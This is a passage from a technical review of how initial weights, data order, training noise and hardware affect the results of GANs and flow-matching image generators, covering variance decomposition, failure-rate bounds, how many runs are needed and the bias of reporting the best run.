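| Mean | 19 | 20 | 21 | 20 |

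With $a=3$ initialisations, $b=3$ other settings and $n=2$ scorings, the first step is to compute four mean squares:

- **Initialisation.** The row means differ from 20 by −2, 0 and 2. Multiply the sum of their squares by $nb=6$ and divide by $a-1=2$, which gives $6\times8/2=24$.
- **Other seeds.** The column means differ from 20 by −1, 0 and 1, which gives $6\times2/2=6$.
- **Interaction.** Subtract the row mean and the column mean from each cell's mean and add 20. Six of the nine results are 1 or −1 and three are 0, which gives $2\times6/4=3$.
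- **Scoring noise.** The squared distances of the 18 scores from their cell means add up to 1.44. Dividing by $ab(n-1)=9$ gives 0.16.

Each mean square mixes several components. For example, the one for initialisations has an expected value of $nb\,\sigma_A^2+n\,\sigma_{AB}^2+\sigma_e^2$, and the interaction's is the same without the first term. Subtracting one from the other isolates each component:

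| Component | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation, $\sigma_A^2$ | (24 − 3)/6 | 3.50 | 63% |
| Other seeds, $\sigma_B^2$ | (6 − 3)/6 | 0.50 | 9% |
| Interaction, $\sigma_{AB}^2$ | (3 − 0.16)/2 | 1.42 | 25% |
| Scoring noise, $\sigma_e^2$ | 0.16 | 0.16 | 3% |

Dividing the mean square for initialisations by the mean square for the interaction tests whether initialisations differ at all. This gives 24/3 = 8, with a p-value of 0.04. Dividing by the scoring noise instead gives a much larger ratio, 150, but tests only whether the initialisations differ under these three settings of the other seeds. Whatever the p-value, three initialisations are too few to estimate their variance precisely.

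The subtraction can produce a negative variance when a component is small, so Gregory recommends restricted maximum likelihood, a fitting method that avoids this. The mean-square formulas also need a full table, and GAN runs sometimes fail and leave gaps in it. Linear mixed-effects models, which *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) applies to machine-learning experiments, can handle these gaps, but the model still has to include the interaction term. In *DECoVaC* (2019), Boquet, Delisle and colleagues trained image classifiers with several seeds and hyperparameter settings, and repeated each combination ten times to expose unseeded variation. Their model has no term for the interaction between seed and hyperparameters, so its residual variance, 14 times that of the seeds, mixes any such interaction with the differences between identical reruns.

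The invented table also shows what a vary-one experiment would have measured. With the other seeds fixed at P, the three runs would have had mean scores of 18, 18 and 21, a variance of 3. The variance would have been 9 at Q and 3 at R. The average is 5, which is the sum of the initialisation component, the interaction and half the scoring noise (3.50 + 1.42 + 0.08). Varying only the other seeds gives an average variance of 2. Varying everything would give 5.5 on average, so initialisation's share would be 91% and the other seeds' share 36%. These total 127% because both include the interaction.

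For the same reason, a spread measured under one fixed data order is not always a lower bound on the full spread, as *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* suggests. It is lower on average over data orders, but under setting Q the variance is 9, above the full variance of 5.5.

"The effect of the initial weights" can therefore mean either $\sigma_A^2$, the part that stays with the weights whatever else changes, or $\sigma_A^2+\sigma_{AB}^2$, how much the score varies when only the weights change. A claim of insensitivity needs the second quantity to be small, because a recipe with $\sigma_A^2$ near zero can still give a different result for every new draw of weights.

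### The FID Lottery

*The FID Lottery*, by Dufour, Efros and Pérez, has the most detailed measurements of this kind for an image generator. Their models use flow matching, which mixes each real image with fresh Gaussian noise and trains a network to predict the direction from noise to image. For the main experiment, they trained a mid-sized model, SiT-B/2, on ImageNet at 256 pixels from 25 seeds, for 400,000 steps each. They then scored each trained network ten times, generating 50,000 new images each time.

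The average FIDs of these runs ranged from 33.75 to 35.42, with the standard deviation of 0.44 mentioned earlier. The scoring noise, which is the standard deviation within a run, was 0.137. Retraining therefore moved the FID 3.2 times as much as redrawing the images, and scoring noise makes up only 9% of the variance of a single FID from a single run. Scoring one network a hundred times would give a very precise FID for that network but would barely reduce the uncertainty about the recipe.

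They then repeated the experiment with one source varying at a time:

| What changed between runs | Runs | Standard deviation | Share of standard deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 25 | 0.438 | 100% | 100% |
| Training noise | 25 | 0.336 | 77% | 59% |
| Initial weights | 25 | 0.294 | 67% | 45% |
| Data order | 24 | 0.221 | 50% | 25% |
| Hardware only (all seeds fixed) | 24 | 0.047 | 11% | 1% |

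*The FID Lottery* reports shares of the standard deviation. These shares are accurate, but they need not add up to 100%, because it is the variances of independent effects that add. For example, two equal, independent sources would each produce half the variance but 71% of the standard deviation. Squaring a ratio of standard deviations gives the share of variance, so the initial weights reproduce $(0.294/0.438)^2=45\%$ of the variance.

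The 67% figure doesn't support the conclusion, in an appendix to the paper, that fixing the initial weights removes only 33% of the variance. The figure is a share of standard deviation, not variance, and it comes from an experiment that fixed the data order and the noise but not the weights.

The variance shares of the three seeded sources still add up to 129%. Interactions could cause this, as in the invented table, because with three sources the sum counts every two-way interaction twice and the three-way interaction three times. Chance could also explain it. A variance estimated from 25 runs has a standard error of about 29% of its value. The three variances add up to 0.248, compared with 0.192 when everything varies, and this 0.056 difference has a standard error of about 0.07. The 129% total is therefore weak evidence of interaction on its own.

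Repeating the training with all seeds fixed isolates the effect of hardware. Numerical differences made the trained weights differ by 5 to 6% of their size, but the FID barely changed, with a spread of 0.047 between runs. Dufour, Efros and Pérez compare this spread with a scoring noise of 0.119 in the same experiment. But each run's FID is an average of ten scores, so its scoring noise should be only about $0.119/\sqrt{10}=0.038$. Most of the 0.047 could still be scoring noise, which strengthens their conclusion that hardware hardly matters for this model.

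### Do good initialisations transfer?

Dufour, Efros and Pérez also ran a crossed experiment. They trained the same model from 10 initialisations, using the same 15 pairings of data order and training noise for each, and scored each run about 11 times. Two of the 150 runs failed to train. Averaged over the pairings, the initialisations' FIDs ranged only from 34.49 to 35.27.

The rankings changed a lot from one pairing to the next. The initialisation with the best average came first in only 5 of the 15 pairings, and the one with the worst average came last in 8. Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings disagree completely and 1 when they are identical, was 0.41. The average rank correlation between two pairings was 0.36. Some initialisations are slightly better than others, but none is reliably good.

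The random-effects model turns these correlations into rough variance shares. Two pairings have only the initialisation effect $A_i$ in common, so the correlation between their scores should be about

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_{AB}^2+\sigma_e^2/11}.$$

If rank correlations are close enough to ordinary ones, the lasting effect of the weights accounts for a little over a third of the variance within a pairing. Scoring noise is tiny after 11 scorings, so nearly all the rest is interaction between the weights and the pairing. The ranking of the 15 pairings differed almost at random from one initialisation to the next, with a Kendall's W of 0.11 to 0.13, which corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.01 to 0.03. The data order and training noise had large effects on the FID, but those effects depended almost entirely on the starting weights.

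This partly conflicts with the vary-one results. If the pairings have almost no lasting effect, changing only the weights should reproduce nearly all the variance, but it reproduced 45%. Chance may explain part of the gap. The vary-one experiment also used a single pairing, which may have produced an unusually small spread, as settings P and R do in the invented table. The crossed test is better evidence about the weights because it doesn't depend on one pairing.

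Interactions can be even stronger. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments with CIFAR-10 classifiers, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23% when only the initial weights varied, 0.25% when only the data order varied, 0.22% when only cuDNN's numerical noise varied, and 0.26% when every source varied. They also tested augmentation separately, and the variances from the four sources add up to about 320% of the variance with every source varying.

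They attribute this to instability. In one experiment they changed a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, and after three epochs the accuracy differed by 10 percentage points. The gap had nearly closed by the end of training, but repeating the experiment with a different weight each time produced almost as much final spread as any other source of randomness. Once training amplifies every difference to the same size, the source of the difference matters little. The length of training also seems to matter. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.38% after 4 epochs, against 0.45% with everything varying. After 64 epochs, any one source produced as much variance as all of them together. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar pattern for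 a small language model. Varying only the initial weights reproduced 86% of the variance, and varying only the data order reproduced 77%, though each figure comes from only five runs.

### What carries over to GANs

The designs and the arithmetic apply to GANs without change, but the percentages from *The FID Lottery* should not be applied to them. Flow matching trains one network toward a fixed regression target. A GAN also has a discriminator with its own starting weights, its target moves as the discriminator learns, and its training noise enters through the generator's input. The finding that hardware barely matters is the least safe to apply to GANs, because it held for a flow-matching model but not for classifiers. GANs could behave like the classifiers if adversarial updates amplify small differences.

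The large GAN comparisons, including the 50 retrainings per method by Lucic and colleagues, report one overall spread for each recipe without dividing it between the generator's weights, the discriminator's weights, the data order and the training noise. A few failed runs could dominate every variance component, so a crossed GAN experiment should also record which combinations failed. If an initialisation fails under every data order, its weights are the likely cause, but if failures are scattered across the table, no initialisation is especially bad.

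Two GAN studies come closer to isolating a source. Yazici and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training*, removed most of the randomness from training. They took 12,800 images from each of three datasets and gave the generator a fixed set of 12,800 noise vectors. They used batches of 3,200, because full-batch training had given much the same results. To measure mode dropping, they took 200 real images and found the average pixel difference between each one and its closest generated image, on a scale of 0 to 255:

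| Training | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 | FFHQ (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 3,200 | 1.55 | 4.88 | 6.57 |
| Batches of 50 | 9.36 | 29.49 | 32.57 |
| Batches of 3,200, random noise added to the noise vectors | 7.15 | 32.16 | 33.90 |

With little randomness, nearly every real image had a close generated match, so the generator dropped almost no modes. It did this by memorising the training set, so it is no use for generating new images. The GAN used the non-saturating loss. Its task, matching $n$ fixed generated points to $n$ real ones, is almost exactly the setting in which Sun and colleagues proved that JS-GAN has traps. It evidently avoided or escaped them, at least from the initial weights used.

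Yazici and colleagues conclude that mode dropping comes mainly from how training optimises the GAN objective, rather than from the objective itself. Their results support that for these small datasets, but don't show how much the initial weights matter, because the study didn't vary them and reports one number per setting with no spread. Removing the randomness also made the generator's task easier, since it had to produce good images from only 12,800 fixed inputs. Repeating the low-noise training from many initialisations would help measure the effect of the weights. Any differences between those runs would come almost entirely from the weights, but the result would apply only to that recipe.

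The second study, *A Controlled Benchmark of Quantum-Latent GAN Augmentation for Brain MRI* by Haider and Figini, compared a simulated quantum generator with an ordinary one of nearly the same size. The synthetic scans were used to help train a classifier that recognises brain tumours. The main results cover eight seeds, but Haider and Figini trained each GAN only once for each amount of data, so the seeds changed only the classifier and the reported spread includes no randomness from the GANs.

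In a separate test, Haider and Figini fixed the classifier's seed and retrained the generators from three seeds. The classifier's accuracy varied by at most 0.023 with 5% of the data and 0.010 with 10%. They describe this variation as comparable to or smaller than the variation from classifier seeds. They expect it to be smaller still with more data, but didn't test this.

We can learn little about the GANs themselves from this result. With 5% of the data, both generators had collapsed to nearly identical images. Adding these synthetic scans made no significant difference to the classifier, so its accuracy can't be used to tell whether the generators were sensitive to their initial weights. The experimenters would need to compare the generators' own scores, such as image diversity, across the three seeds.

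Fixing the initial weights can also hide a method's sensitivity to them. *Unsupervised Learning of Solutions to Differential Equations with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) reports that the initial weights of both networks could substantially affect the final error. Choosing one set of weights before tuning the hyperparameters and keeping it from then on made the results much steadier, but only for that set. In 500 runs that varied the weight seeds and learning rates, every weight seed had some settings that gave very accurate solutions, so the sensitivity may partly be an interaction between the weights and the learning rates. Reusing the tuned learning rates with new weights could therefore bring the instability back.

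## How many runs are needed, and how should they be carried out and reported?

Three to five runs can expose a recipe that is badly sensitive to its initial weights, but they cannot show that a recipe is insensitive. It takes 59 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 5% or more, and about 25 runs to know the between-run spread to within 40%. Both numbers assume that the experimenter settles the rules before seeing any scores, so the steps have to come in this order:

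1. Freeze the recipe, including the initialisation scheme, the software versions and the number of generated images per score.
2. Tune the hyperparameters on seeds that the final runs will not reuse.
3. Write down what counts as a failed run, which checkpoint supplies the score, and how many runs there will be.
4. Draw the initialisations and save them, and give every method with the same architecture the same ones.
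5. Train every run to the end of the schedule or to failure, with new seeds for the data order and the training noise unless the design crosses them.
6. Report every run.

### Tuning, stopping and sharing weights

Tuning needs several seeds per setting, because the setting with the best score may work only some of the time. *The FID Lottery* tests ten learning rates on four model sizes, with ten seeds for each combination. The highest rate gave the best average FID for every size, but at that rate three of the ten runs of the smallest model and one of the ten runs of the largest diverged. A researcher who tried one seed per learning rate on the smallest model would have had a 70% chance of missing the divergence.

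The final runs need new seeds because hyperparameters can suit the particular seed used to tune them. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found on five tasks, including image classification and language understanding, that repeating the hyperparameter search changed the results about as much as changing the initial weights did. To support a claim about a method rather than one tuned recipe, researchers should therefore ideally repeat the search for every run. In the paper's experiments, 100 results took 1,070 hours with a new search each time, against 21 hours after a single search. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend the single search, provided that everything else varies between runs.

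Varying only the initial weights did much less for their estimates of average performance. Even on the task where it worked best, up to 100 such runs were worth only about two fully independent ones. The runs shared their other random choices, so their scores were correlated. If the average correlation is $\rho$, then $k$ runs are worth about

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent runs, which can never exceed $1/\rho$. This is the reason for drawing new data orders and noise in step 5.

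A failure criterion can be as simple as a loss that becomes infinite, fewer than 900 modes covered on Stacked MNIST, or an FID above twice the median of the tuning runs. The exact threshold matters less than setting it early. If a machine crashes, the experimenter should restart the run from the same initial weights and seeds, and count it as a failure only if the training itself breaks down.

The simplest checkpoint rule is to score every run after the same number of steps. Using each run's best checkpoint, as the Google Brain study did, hides late collapses and makes scores look better by chance. If 20 checkpoints of a run are equally good and the scoring noise is 0.137, the figure from *The FID Lottery*, the best of the 20 scores will beat their mean by about 0.26 on average through luck alone. Anyone who wants to choose checkpoints by FID can do so on one set of generated images and report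 the FID of a fresh set.

The number of runs has to be fixed in advance because people are tempted to try again after a failure. A recipe that fails 20% of the time has a 33% chance of completing five runs without a failure. If the experimenter is willing to blame a failed first batch on a bug and run five more, the chance of getting a batch without failures to report rises to 55%.

Sharing initialisations lets the experimenter compare two methods run by run and see, for example, whether method B also collapses from the four starting points where method A did. Sharing also reduces noise in the average difference if starts that are good for one method tend to be good for the other, which may not be the case. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, examined two ways of training an image model with the same two seeds.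 The correlation between the methods' scores on individual images was 0.878 for runs with the same seed and 0.876 for runs with different seeds, so sharing seeds did not help in that case. When the architectures differ, a shared seed produces unrelated initial weights, so there is no basis for pairing the runs.

### How many failures can go unseen

If a recipe fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs show no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the largest failure rate that $n$ clean runs leave plausible, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound:

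$$p_{max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs | Chance of no failures if the true rate is 20% | Chance of no failures if the true rate is 5% | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 86% | 63% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 45% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 26% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 28% | 11% |
| 59 | under 0.01% | 4.8% | 4.95% |

For more than about 20 runs, the bound is close to $3/n$.

A 20% failure rate is plausible for a GAN. The results table of Lucic and colleagues has a special mark for entries where up to 20% of runs failed. In the Stacked MNIST experiment by Falkiewicz and colleagues, the plain GAN failed in one of five runs, while WGAN-GP and KSGAN failed in none. The exact 95% interval for one failure in five is 0.5% to 72%, and a recipe with a true failure rate of 20% would show no failures in about a third of five-run experiments. The mode counts are good evidence that the plain GAN has a problem,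 but they don't establish that the other two are free of it.

Even a good recipe that fails 1% of the time would complete 59 runs without a failure only 55% of the time. The experimenter can instead plan for 93 runs and allow one failure, which also puts the upper bound on the failure rate just under 5%. The same recipe would pass that test 76% of the time. The experimenter has to choose a plan before the first run, because switching to the second plan after seeing a failure weakens the guarantee.

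### How well a few runs measure the spread

For scores that follow a normal distribution, the uncertainty in a standard deviation has an exact form. Let $s$ be the standard deviation measured from $n$ runs. The 95% interval for the true value runs from

$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}}\quad\text{to}\quad s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}},$$

where the $\chi^2$ values are quantiles of the chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom.

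| Runs | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 × estimate | 6.28 × estimate |
| 5 | 0.60 × | 2.87 × |
| 10 | 0.69 × | 1.83 × |
| 25 | 0.78 × | 1.39 × |
| 50 | 0.84 × | 1.25 × |

The interval extends further above the estimate than below it, and a claim of insensitivity depends on the upper end. Sun and colleagues' figures at full network width, 0.18 for JS-GAN and 0.57 for RS-GAN, may come from only three runs each. If so, the interval for JS-GAN is 0.09 to 1.13, which includes RS-GAN's figure, so we can't conclude which loss is steadier at that width.

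Small samples also tend to give a standard deviation that is too low. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), a tutorial on reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward), reports simulations in which the estimate from five runs was 6% too low on average, and an estimate 40% too low was not unusual. In the tutorial's example, an estimate that low would lead an experimenter to plan 7 runs per method when 17 are needed.

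### Scores with two peaks

The chi-squared interval fails badly when most runs succeed and a few collapse. In the earlier illustration of LSGAN on CIFAR-10, 88% of runs score about 70 and 12% score about 216. If the successful runs have a standard deviation of 3, the standard deviation over all runs is about 47. But five runs include no failure 53% of the time, and an experimenter who sees only successes will measure a standard deviation near 3 and report an upper limit near 9. The supposed 95% interval therefore misses the true value more than half the time. Ten runs are still not enough, because they include no failure 28% of the time.

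Real scores have such tails, even without an adversary. Knopov and Shvai used a public collection of 1,000 small CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with the same recipe from different seeds. Most had similar accuracy, but a minority were much worse, and the lowest was 8 percentage points below the median. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds.

When scores have two peaks, the experimenter should report the number of failed runs with its exact confidence interval, then the distribution of the scores. Quantiles suit the distribution because they assume nothing about its shape. They can also include a diverged run that has no FID, by counting it as worse than every finished run, whereas a mean has to leave it out. The uncertainty of a median can be found by counting too. Each run is equally likely to fall above or below the true median, so the range from the lowest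 to the highest of five scores contains it 94% of the time, and the range from the second lowest to the second highest of ten does so 98% of the time. Extreme quantiles need far more runs. By the same arithmetic as for failures, it takes 59 runs to be 95% sure that at least one falls in the worst 5% of outcomes.

Another option is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed runs with replacement, recomputes the statistic, and uses the spread of the results as the uncertainty. It doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it can't account for failures that the sample doesn't contain. Colas and colleagues tested it by randomly splitting 42 runs of a single reinforcement-learning algorithm into two groups. With small groups, a bootstrap test set to a 5% error rate falsely found a difference about 10% of the time, and they advise against using it with fewer than 20 runs. *Synthetic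 and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), an object-detection study with four seeds per setting, reports bootstrap intervals but presents them only as descriptions of the four observed runs.

That study also plots every seed's result, which is the easiest safeguard. On Stacked MNIST, the plot clearly shows that one run of the plain GAN collapsed, which is hard to tell from the summary "808 ± 397".

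### Planning the number from a pilot

To compare the average scores of two methods, the usual formula for the number of runs per method is

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}\approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the between-run spread, $\Delta$ the smallest difference worth detecting, and the two $z$ values are normal quantiles. The 15.7 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, applies it to a spread of 0.05 and gets 16 runs for a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. For a GAN with the spread that Lucic and colleagues measured for WGAN on CIFAR-10, 2.3, a difference of 3 in FID takes 10 runs per method and a difference of 1 takes 84.

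Yes-or-no outcomes require more runs. In the game-playing experiments by Reveron-Fonseca, detecting a 10-point difference in the share of agents that learn the task would take 93 seeds, and detecting a 5-point difference would take 369. Showing that one GAN loss fails slightly less often than another would probably take a similar number.

The formula requires a value for $\sigma$, which usually comes from a small pilot. Advice on the pilot's size varies. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten seeds, and Colas and colleagues suggest at least 20. Knopov and Shvai first suggested four to six runs per method, then tested pilots of five on their collection of 1,000 classifiers. They drew a pilot, computed the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of success, and drew that many fresh runs. Two thirds of the pilots led to too few runs, and in one setting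 the experiments succeeded only 66% of the time. Replacing the pilot's variance with its upper 80% confidence limit, which is about 1.7 times as large for a pilot of this size, raised the success rate to 80% and the typical plan from 9 to 14 runs per method.

This correction is the better choice when runs take a lot of compute, but it was derived for normally distributed scores. With these skewed scores, the limit covered the true variance in only 61% of pilots. A failed run in the pilot is a reason to study the failures before planning anything else. Knopov and Shvai also exclude the pilot runs from the final analysis, because reusing data that helped determine the number of runs can distort the test.

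### More images or more runs?

Generating more images reduces only the scoring noise, so it cannot replace more runs. A short calculation shows how little it helps. With $N$ runs, $K$ scorings of each, a between-run spread of $\sigma_b$ and scoring noise of $\sigma_w$, the standard error of the recipe's average FID is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{NK}}.$$

Only the second term shrinks as $K$ grows. The values from *The FID Lottery*, with the small contribution of scoring noise removed from the first, are about 0.436 and 0.137:

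| Runs | Scorings per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.14 |

Training a second network improves the estimate more than scoring the first one a thousand times. For a fixed compute budget, the standard error is smallest when each trained network is scored $K=(\sigma_w/\sigma_b)\sqrt{r}$ times, where $\sigma_w$ is the scoring noise, $\sigma_b$ is the spread between runs, and training one network takes $r$ times as much compute as scoring it once. If $r=100$ and $\sigma_w/\sigma_b$ is about 0.3, $K$ is about three. The ratio will be different for GANs, but a few scorings per run are enough unless the scoring noise is large compared with the spread between runs.

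### What the best run conceals

The gap between the best run and the mean grows with the number of runs, from the 1.5 standard deviations already given for ten normally distributed scores to 2.25 for 50. These figures use means and standard deviations that Lucic and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10:

| Method | Mean FID | Standard deviation | Expected best of 10 | Expected best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
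| WGAN | 55.2 | 2.3 | 51.7 | 50.0 |
| WGAN-GP | 55.8 | 0.9 | 54.4 | 53.8 |
| Non-saturating loss | 58.5 | 1.9 | 55.6 | 54.2 |

The best of 50 runs with the non-saturating loss would probably beat the average WGAN run, even though the non-saturating loss is 3.3 worse on average. Reporting the best run also tends to favour methods that are sensitive to initialisation. WGAN and WGAN-GP differ by 0.6 on average but by 3.8 in the best of 50, purely because WGAN varies more.

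The effect also occurs outside GANs. With the largest model in *The FID Lottery*, the fastest of about 20 seeds needed half as much training as the slowest to reach the same FID. A researcher comparing those two runs could have reported that training was twice as fast, even though only the seed had changed.

Karras and colleagues write in their appendix that their mean Inception Score over ten runs, 8.56, is much more meaningful than the headline 8.80 from their best run, because a single run can be lucky, "as we were". The ±0.05 on the best run comes from the score calculation for one network, while the ±0.06 on the mean is the spread between runs. Even the mean uses the highest score each run reached during training.

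The best run, at 8.80, is four standard deviations above the mean, which should happen about once in 30,000 runs if scores are normally distributed. But the standard deviation is itself uncertain. With ten runs it could be as high as 0.11, in which case a score of 8.80 would happen about once in 70 runs. Either Karras and colleagues trained many more than ten networks, or the scores have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution. The mean also beats the previous best score without class labels, 7.90, but by 0.66 instead of 0.90.

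*AdaGAN* (Tolstikhin, Gelly and colleagues, 2017) is a better model of reporting. Its method trains a series of GANs, each on data reweighted towards the examples that the earlier ones missed, and combines the generators. The paper tests this on clusters of points in the plane and scores each generator by the share of the real data it covers. For every setting, it reports the median over 35 seeds and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. A plain GAN on two clusters had a median coverage of 0.88 and a range of 0.4 to 1.0. From the median alone, a reader could not tell that some runs missed much of the data. With ten clusters, the plain GAN's median was 0.59 (0.2 to 0.7), while a combination of ten AdaGAN generators had a median of 1.00 (1.0 to 1.0).

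This range describes how much individual runs differ. They point out that it is not a confidence interval for the median. With more runs, a confidence interval would shrink towards a point, while the range would settle at a fixed width. The ends of the range are imprecise, since with 35 runs each depends on the two or three most extreme scores at that end. They also chose the learning rate separately for each run, so the range describes the recipe together with its tuning.

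The same experiments show how picking the best run affects the results of a GAN that sometimes fails. On data with three clusters, median coverage was 0.63 for a single plain GAN, 0.91 for the best of three runs, and 0.98 for the best of ten. Ten runs almost always include a success, so reporting only the best one hides the failures almost completely. Tolstikhin and colleagues note that the best-run figures are slightly too high because they chose the best run using the same score they reported.

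Reporting the best of ten runs is legitimate when users will also train ten networks and keep one. The report should then count all ten runs as the compute required, and give the distribution of the best score across sets of ten. Lucic and colleagues propose reporting this kind of distribution for whole tuning budgets, and estimate it by resampling 100 trained models 5,000 times.

### What cheap experiments can replace

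The obvious objection to all this is the amount of compute it requires. *Position* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning benchmarks, concludes that ranking algorithms reliably can take hundreds to thousands of seeds per task, with no shortcut. It recommends experiments that explain how an algorithm behaves over experiments that rank algorithms. Studies of initialisation have a somewhat easier task, because they can examine one recipe's failures without ranking it against others that perform about as well.

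An experimenter can also reject bad recipes after few runs by stopping at the first failure or after 59 clean runs. A recipe that fails 20% of the time will need only five runs on average. Only recipes that may deserve to be called insensitive to the initial weights will go through all 59. An experimenter who stops this way should report the rule, because one failure in three runs under such a plan is a poor estimate of the failure rate.

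Smaller networks and shorter runs can replace only some full-scale training. In *The FID Lottery*, the relative spread changed little with model size, so a small model gives a usable first guess of a large model's spread. But at the end of training the spread was 0.74% for the smallest model and 1.72% for the second largest. Since the number of runs depends on the square of the spread, planning from the smallest model would have given less than a fifth of the runs needed for the second largest. Early checkpoints are also poor guides to which seeds will do well, because the ranking of seeds after a tenth of the training had a correlation of only 0.39 to 0.61 with the final ranking. Dufour, Efros and Pérez leave open whether a measurement that takes less computation could predict the spread.

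GANs are harder to shrink, because the spread of results can change drastically with network size. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, JS-GAN's standard deviation was more than 20 times as large at a quarter of the channels as at full width, so testing only the narrow network would have greatly exaggerated the variation. Shortening the runs can hide instability. The large GANs of Brock and colleagues all collapsed after about 165,000 iterations, so an experiment that stopped at 100,000 would have counted all eight as successes.

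A small-scale experiment is therefore good for finding failures, comparing explanations of them and choosing which recipes to run at full scale, but it can't put an upper bound on the large model's failure rate. A team that does ten full-scale runs and sees no failures can claim only that the failure rate is below 26%, however many small networks it has trained.

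## How can a method be tested from deliberately difficult starting points?

An experimenter can build or collect starting weights from which training tends to fail, then run every method from each one. Testing from random draws shows how often a method fails under one initialisation scheme, but it can easily miss a kind of bad start that the scheme rarely produces.

### Why random draws miss rare bad starts

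Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, study systems that can settle into several states. The "basin stability" of a state is the probability that the system ends up there from a start drawn from a stated distribution. To estimate it, they draw $N$ starts, simulate each until its outcome is clear, and calculate the fraction that reach that state. If the true probability is $S$, the standard error is $\sqrt{S(1-S)/N}$, however many dimensions the system has.

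Estimating how often a common failure occurs takes no more runs for a GAN with 50 million weights than for a toy model. Rare failures take more runs, because if a fraction $S$ of initial draws fail, an estimate of $S$ from $N$ runs has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{NS}$. If one draw in a thousand leads to collapse, 59 runs will miss it 94% of the time, and reducing the relative error to 50% takes about 4,000 runs.

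The probability also depends on the distribution of starts, so a clean record under one initialisation scheme doesn't carry over to another.

A deliberate test starts training from chosen weights and measures what happens from there. Some models provably have bad starts. Becker and colleagues study a generated point that is far from every real point and every other generated point, with a weakly regularised discriminator. They prove that if the regularisation is weak enough, then for any position of the point and any direction, some initial discriminator moves the point in that direction at constant speed forever. At each step, the discriminator lowers its score around the point's current position. This leaves a trail of low scores behind the point, and the generator's update pushes the point away from the trail. If the initial discriminator already contains such a trail, the point never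 stops. Since a bad discriminator exists for every position of the point, a test that varies only the generator's start can miss this failure.

### A map of good and bad starts

Li and colleagues ran a systematic test on their small GAN, in which the generator has two means and the discriminator has two intervals:

1. They set the true means to −0.5 and 0.5, and laid out a grid of starting values for the generator's two means, each running from −1 to 1.
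2. At each grid point, they drew random starting intervals for the discriminator and trained for 3,000 steps with a step size of 0.3.
3. They counted the run as a success if the generator ended within a total variation distance of 0.1 from the true distribution.
4. They repeated this 120 times at each grid point and plotted the share of successes as a heat map.

Li and colleagues did this for ordinary gradient steps, unrolled training with five unrolling steps, and training with the optimal discriminator. Training with the optimal discriminator succeeded from every start except those with two equal means. Ordinary training often failed, and unrolled training failed less often but still frequently. Changing the grid, the number of steps and the other settings made no qualitative difference. When they repeated the experiment with the absolute value of the original loss, success was more common,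 but ordinary and unrolled training still often failed.

With 120 repeats, the standard error of each share is at most 4.6 percentage points, so the map can reliably show which generator starts are harder. The repeats add no information for the optimal discriminator, because it replaces the random intervals before the generator's first step.

All three methods fail when the generator's two means start out equal. If the discriminator's intervals are $[\ell_1,r_1]$ and $[\ell_2,r_2]$, the gradient on mean $\mu_j$ is

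$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{2}\left[\varphi(r_i-\mu_j)-\varphi(\ell_i-\mu_j)\right],$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The formula is the same for both means, so equal means can never separate. Unrolling the discriminator or optimising it fully doesn't help, because both procedures also treat the two means identically. The generator can then produce only a single bell curve. Unlike random draws, a grid with the same values on both axes contains a whole diagonal of such starts.

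However, this criterion can count a collapsed generator as a success. The true means are only one standard deviation apart, so a single bell curve centred at 0 fits the data fairly well. Its total variation distance from the true mixture is 0.058, which is below the threshold. Two equal means trained against the optimal discriminator should settle near 0, yet Li and colleagues report failure there. This may be because their code left out the factor of one half in the definition of total variation distance, which would make the distance 0.116, just over the threshold. With true means at −2 and 2, the same collapse would give a distance of 0.57, so the exact threshold would hardly matter. Experimenters should compute the score of a known failure before fixing a threshold.

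### A good generator with a bad discriminator

Sun and colleagues made difficult starting points for larger GANs from finished training runs. Their theory predicts that JS-GAN has bad starting points and that RS-GAN is less vulnerable to them. They tested this on five clusters of points in the plane. With either loss, some runs recovered all five clusters and others collapsed. For each loss, they then trained the generator from a successful run together with the discriminator from a collapsed run.

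The generator in such a pair already produces the right distribution, but the discriminator learned to score samples from a collapsed one. As in the Dirac-GAN, a discriminator with the wrong slope can push good samples away from the data. The test therefore measures whether training can correct the discriminator before the generator moves far from the right distribution.

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment 50 times and scored each result by

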